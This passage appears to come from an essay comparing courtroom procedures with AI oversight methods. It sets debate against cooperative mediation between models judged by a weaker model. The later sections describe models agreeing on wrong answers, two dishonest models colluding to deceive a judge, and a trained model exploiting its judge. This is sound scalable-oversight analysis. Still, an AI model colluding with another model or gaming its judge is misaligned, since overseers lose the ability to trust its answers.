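Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked separately at cases where the decisive fact never came out. In Shin's theory, a judge should do better in these cases after hearing opposed parties, because the judge can draw conclusions from a party's silence. In the experiment, however, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. The adversarial referees were more inclined to split the disputed sum equally, so they may not have made the inference from silence that Shin's theory requires.

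### Advocates who try to help the judge

The other way to save money is for advocates to stop competing, which Lind and colleagues tested in their experiment where law students bought facts about a stabbing. The researchers paired the students' results to represent different legal systems. Two students with partisan instructions represented an adversarial system, and two with neutral instructions represented an inquisitorial one. A mixed pair had one of each, like a German criminal court in which the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less so.

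The table shows the share of presented facts that favoured one party, for each number of discovered facts that favoured it. In the mixed pair, that party is the partisan student's client.

| Pair of advocates | 25% of discovered facts favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Two partisan | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 33% | 60% | 88% |

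Two partisans misrepresented the evidence only when it was uneven, because the student with the weaker case then searched harder. Making only one advocate cooperative created a new mismatch, even though neither was more skilled, because the pair then always favoured the partisan's client.

Rivalry did not give the judge more facts. When the evidence was uneven, the partisan pairs presented an average of 18.1 different facts and the neutral pairs 19.9, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, two partisans bought about 44.5 facts and two neutral students about 42.5, even though the neutral students could have kept more points, and so earned more money, by buying nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that impartial investigators need stronger incentives did not apply to this short task, though it might apply to people who investigate cases for a living.

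Lind and colleagues offer one defence of the partisans' distortion, which is that the facts advocates happen to find may not be typical of all the facts, and extra searching by the losing side partly corrects for that. Suppose a judge convicts only if at least 70% of the evidence points to guilt, and 75% of the first facts found do. The judge convicts after neutral presentation but acquits after partisan presentation, which reduces the share to 64%. The partisans prevented a wrongful conviction if the full evidence was balanced, but they caused a mistake under the judge's own standard if 75% of it pointed to guilt.

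### A court that favours the side in the right

Guerra and colleagues tested Parisi's prediction about spending with 234 students in Lausanne, who played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay between 20 and 90 points to be careful, which reduced the chance of an injury from 50% to 10%. An injured patient could sue for 100 points. In court, both sides chose how much to spend without knowing the other's choice. A computer acted as the judge and gave a head start to the side in the right, either a careful doctor or the patient of a careless one. To win, the other side had to outspend that side by more than the head start, which was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

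| Result | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per side, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per side after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Share of disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Share of doctors who were careful, no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |

Both versions cost more than the theory predicted. In the adversarial version without settlement, the two sides were fighting over 100 points and together spent about 106. The inquisitorial version reduced spending by about a quarter, whereas the model predicted more than 60%. The effect on care is less certain, because it was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the cost of care.

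Fewer disputes settled in the inquisitorial version, probably because the parties had less to gain by avoiding a cheaper trial. But the inquisitorial version still cost less overall. If failed talks lead to a trial at the average cost in the table and settlements cost nothing, the parties spend an average of about 58 points per dispute, compared with 73 in the adversarial version.

As the model predicted, careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version (74.5%, compared with 52% in the adversarial version). But the computer always knew who was right, and its knowledge cost nothing, so this gain in accuracy doesn't show that active judges are good at finding the truth. If a judge gave the 70-point head start to the wrong side in one case out of five, and both sides knew who had it, the model would predict that the right side wins 65% of the time. The experiment is better evidence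 about how parties respond to a well-informed judge than about how judges become informed.

### AI models that can change their answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced AI debate with a procedure based on mediation:

1. Two strong models answer a question independently. The experiment kept only questions on which they disagreed and one of them was right.
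2. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the disputed premise or step that their disagreement depends on.
3. Each revises its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and explains its choice.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

In the debate version, both models had to defend their first answers for all five turns. The judge did not investigate in either version. The models are more like Lind's neutral students than like an active judge.

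The experiment used 620 questions from three difficult sets covering science and other expert subjects. On average, two weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have been right half the time, so debate did not help these judges choose. The advantage of cooperation was 21.3 percentage points when the advocates were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 points when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

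Jiang and colleagues then compared three judges of different strengths on the GPT-4o and Claude exchanges. Cooperation scored 6.3 points higher than debate on average with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the stronger ones.

Cooperation makes the judge's ability almost irrelevant. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Suppose two models agree on the right answer to 57 of 100 questions and on a wrong answer to the rest. Any judge that accepts their answers is right 57 times, however capable it is. In a debate, a judge that can't follow the arguments is right about 50 times, seven fewer than with cooperation, but one that can follow some of them might be right 60 times, three more than with cooperation.

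The evidence for this reversal is thin. It comes from only one pair of advocates, because the judges of the other pair hardly differed in ability. The losses for stronger judges are also small.

Cooperation can also be shorter than debate. GLM-4.6 and Kimi often agreed within two turns, while every debate ran for five. But it was sometimes better to use a simpler method, in which the models argued separately without any exchange. When the judges read separate arguments from GPT-4o and Claude, they were right 59.3% of the time, compared with 56.5% after cooperation. Always choosing Claude's first answer would have been right 64.4% of the time, but a judge would have to know in advance that Claude was the better model.

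### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The most serious problem with cooperation is that the advocates may persuade each other of a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They repeated the experiment with questions chosen so that each model started out right about half the time. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right only 34% to 36% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude cooperated. In the main experiment, those two models nearly always agreed and the judge nearly always accepted their answer, so they probably agreed on a wrong answer to about two thirds of these questions. Debate did no better on average, but the judge still saw the right answer.

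GPT-4o was especially quick to give in. About 50% of its moves were from a wrong answer to the right one, but another 36% were from right to wrong. The published calibration scores imply that GLM-4.6 reported high confidence on nearly every move, whether it ended up right or wrong, so the judge could not have used confidence to spot the bad moves.

These figures exclude questions that both models initially got wrong, because the experiment needed one right answer in each pair. Cooperation cannot reveal an error that neither model recognises. An ordinary debate between the two may also miss it, though assigning one to attack their shared answer would at least give that model a reason to look for a mistake.

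Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advocates try to follow their instructions honestly. They argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat debate as well. But debate gives each model a reason to expose the other's lies, which two models that agree to deceive would lack. Training could make this worse if a developer rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their answer, because they could earn the reward by quickly agreeing on anything plausible. The experiment used already trained models and did not test this.

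### Judges with opinions and limited time

An active judge in court can reach a false conclusion on their own. One concern in Zywicki's review of Tullock's arguments is that a judge who has seen most defendants found guilty may start the next case expecting guilt. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind found in 1972 that decision makers' prior bias had less effect when two people presented the facts than when one did. The experiment varied the number of presenters, not how much the judge investigated, so it is only indirect evidence against an active judge.

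Zywicki argues that judges may also stop searching for evidence too soon, because they spend the time on the search but don't bear the consequences of a wrong decision. Tullock thought they would search about the right amount, since they have to sit through every extra witness themselves. Being reversed on appeal seems to do little harm to a judge's chances of promotion, and an appeal court may not notice evidence that the judge never looked for. In an adversarial court, the losing party can put on record the evidence that the judge refused to hear.

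But extra facts are worth little if they would not change the decision. Zywicki thinks the key witnesses and arguments usually emerge early, no matter who looks for them. He also thinks supporters of adversarial procedure should have to show that its extra accuracy justifies its higher cost.

AI judges can also put in less effort over time. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, the judge's explanations became much shorter as the model learned to exploit the judge. A developer can at least measure this on questions with known answers and require the judge to run a program or look up a quotation before deciding. Jiang and colleagues leave the effect of a more active judge to later research.

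### Where each procedure works better

An active judge is most useful when the judge can find and check evidence cheaply, or when one side is hiding something the other does not suspect. The case for an active judge is also stronger when there are more parties. In Parisi's model, N parties competing for the same award together spend (N − 1)/N of the contested amount, which is two thirds for three parties and 90% for ten. Unlike making the loser pay, giving the judge's findings more weight can also protect people who can't afford a good lawyer, because the outcome depends less on what the lawyers do.

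Opposed advocates are more useful when they understand the evidence better than the judge does, as in a dispute about a specialised trade, and when one side has some idea of what the other is hiding. They also help when the judge has strong prior opinions, or can tell which side should have had proof and draws the right conclusion when that side offers none. Parisi adds criminal cases, where convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one, and cases that set an example for many others. In both, the benefit of avoiding a mistake may justify spending that would be wasteful in an ordinary contract dispute.

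For AI models, cooperation makes most sense when the judge is too weak to follow a debate and there is good reason to believe that the models are honest and make different mistakes. Debate is safer when the models may be dishonest, provided the judge can check the points they disagree on. A developer could also combine the two by letting the models cooperate and then asking another model to attack whatever they agree on. In the programming and puzzle experiment, one independent critique helped about as much as a full debate, which suggests that this last step would not need a long exchange. The critic would help only if it could recognise mistakes that the cooperating models had missed.
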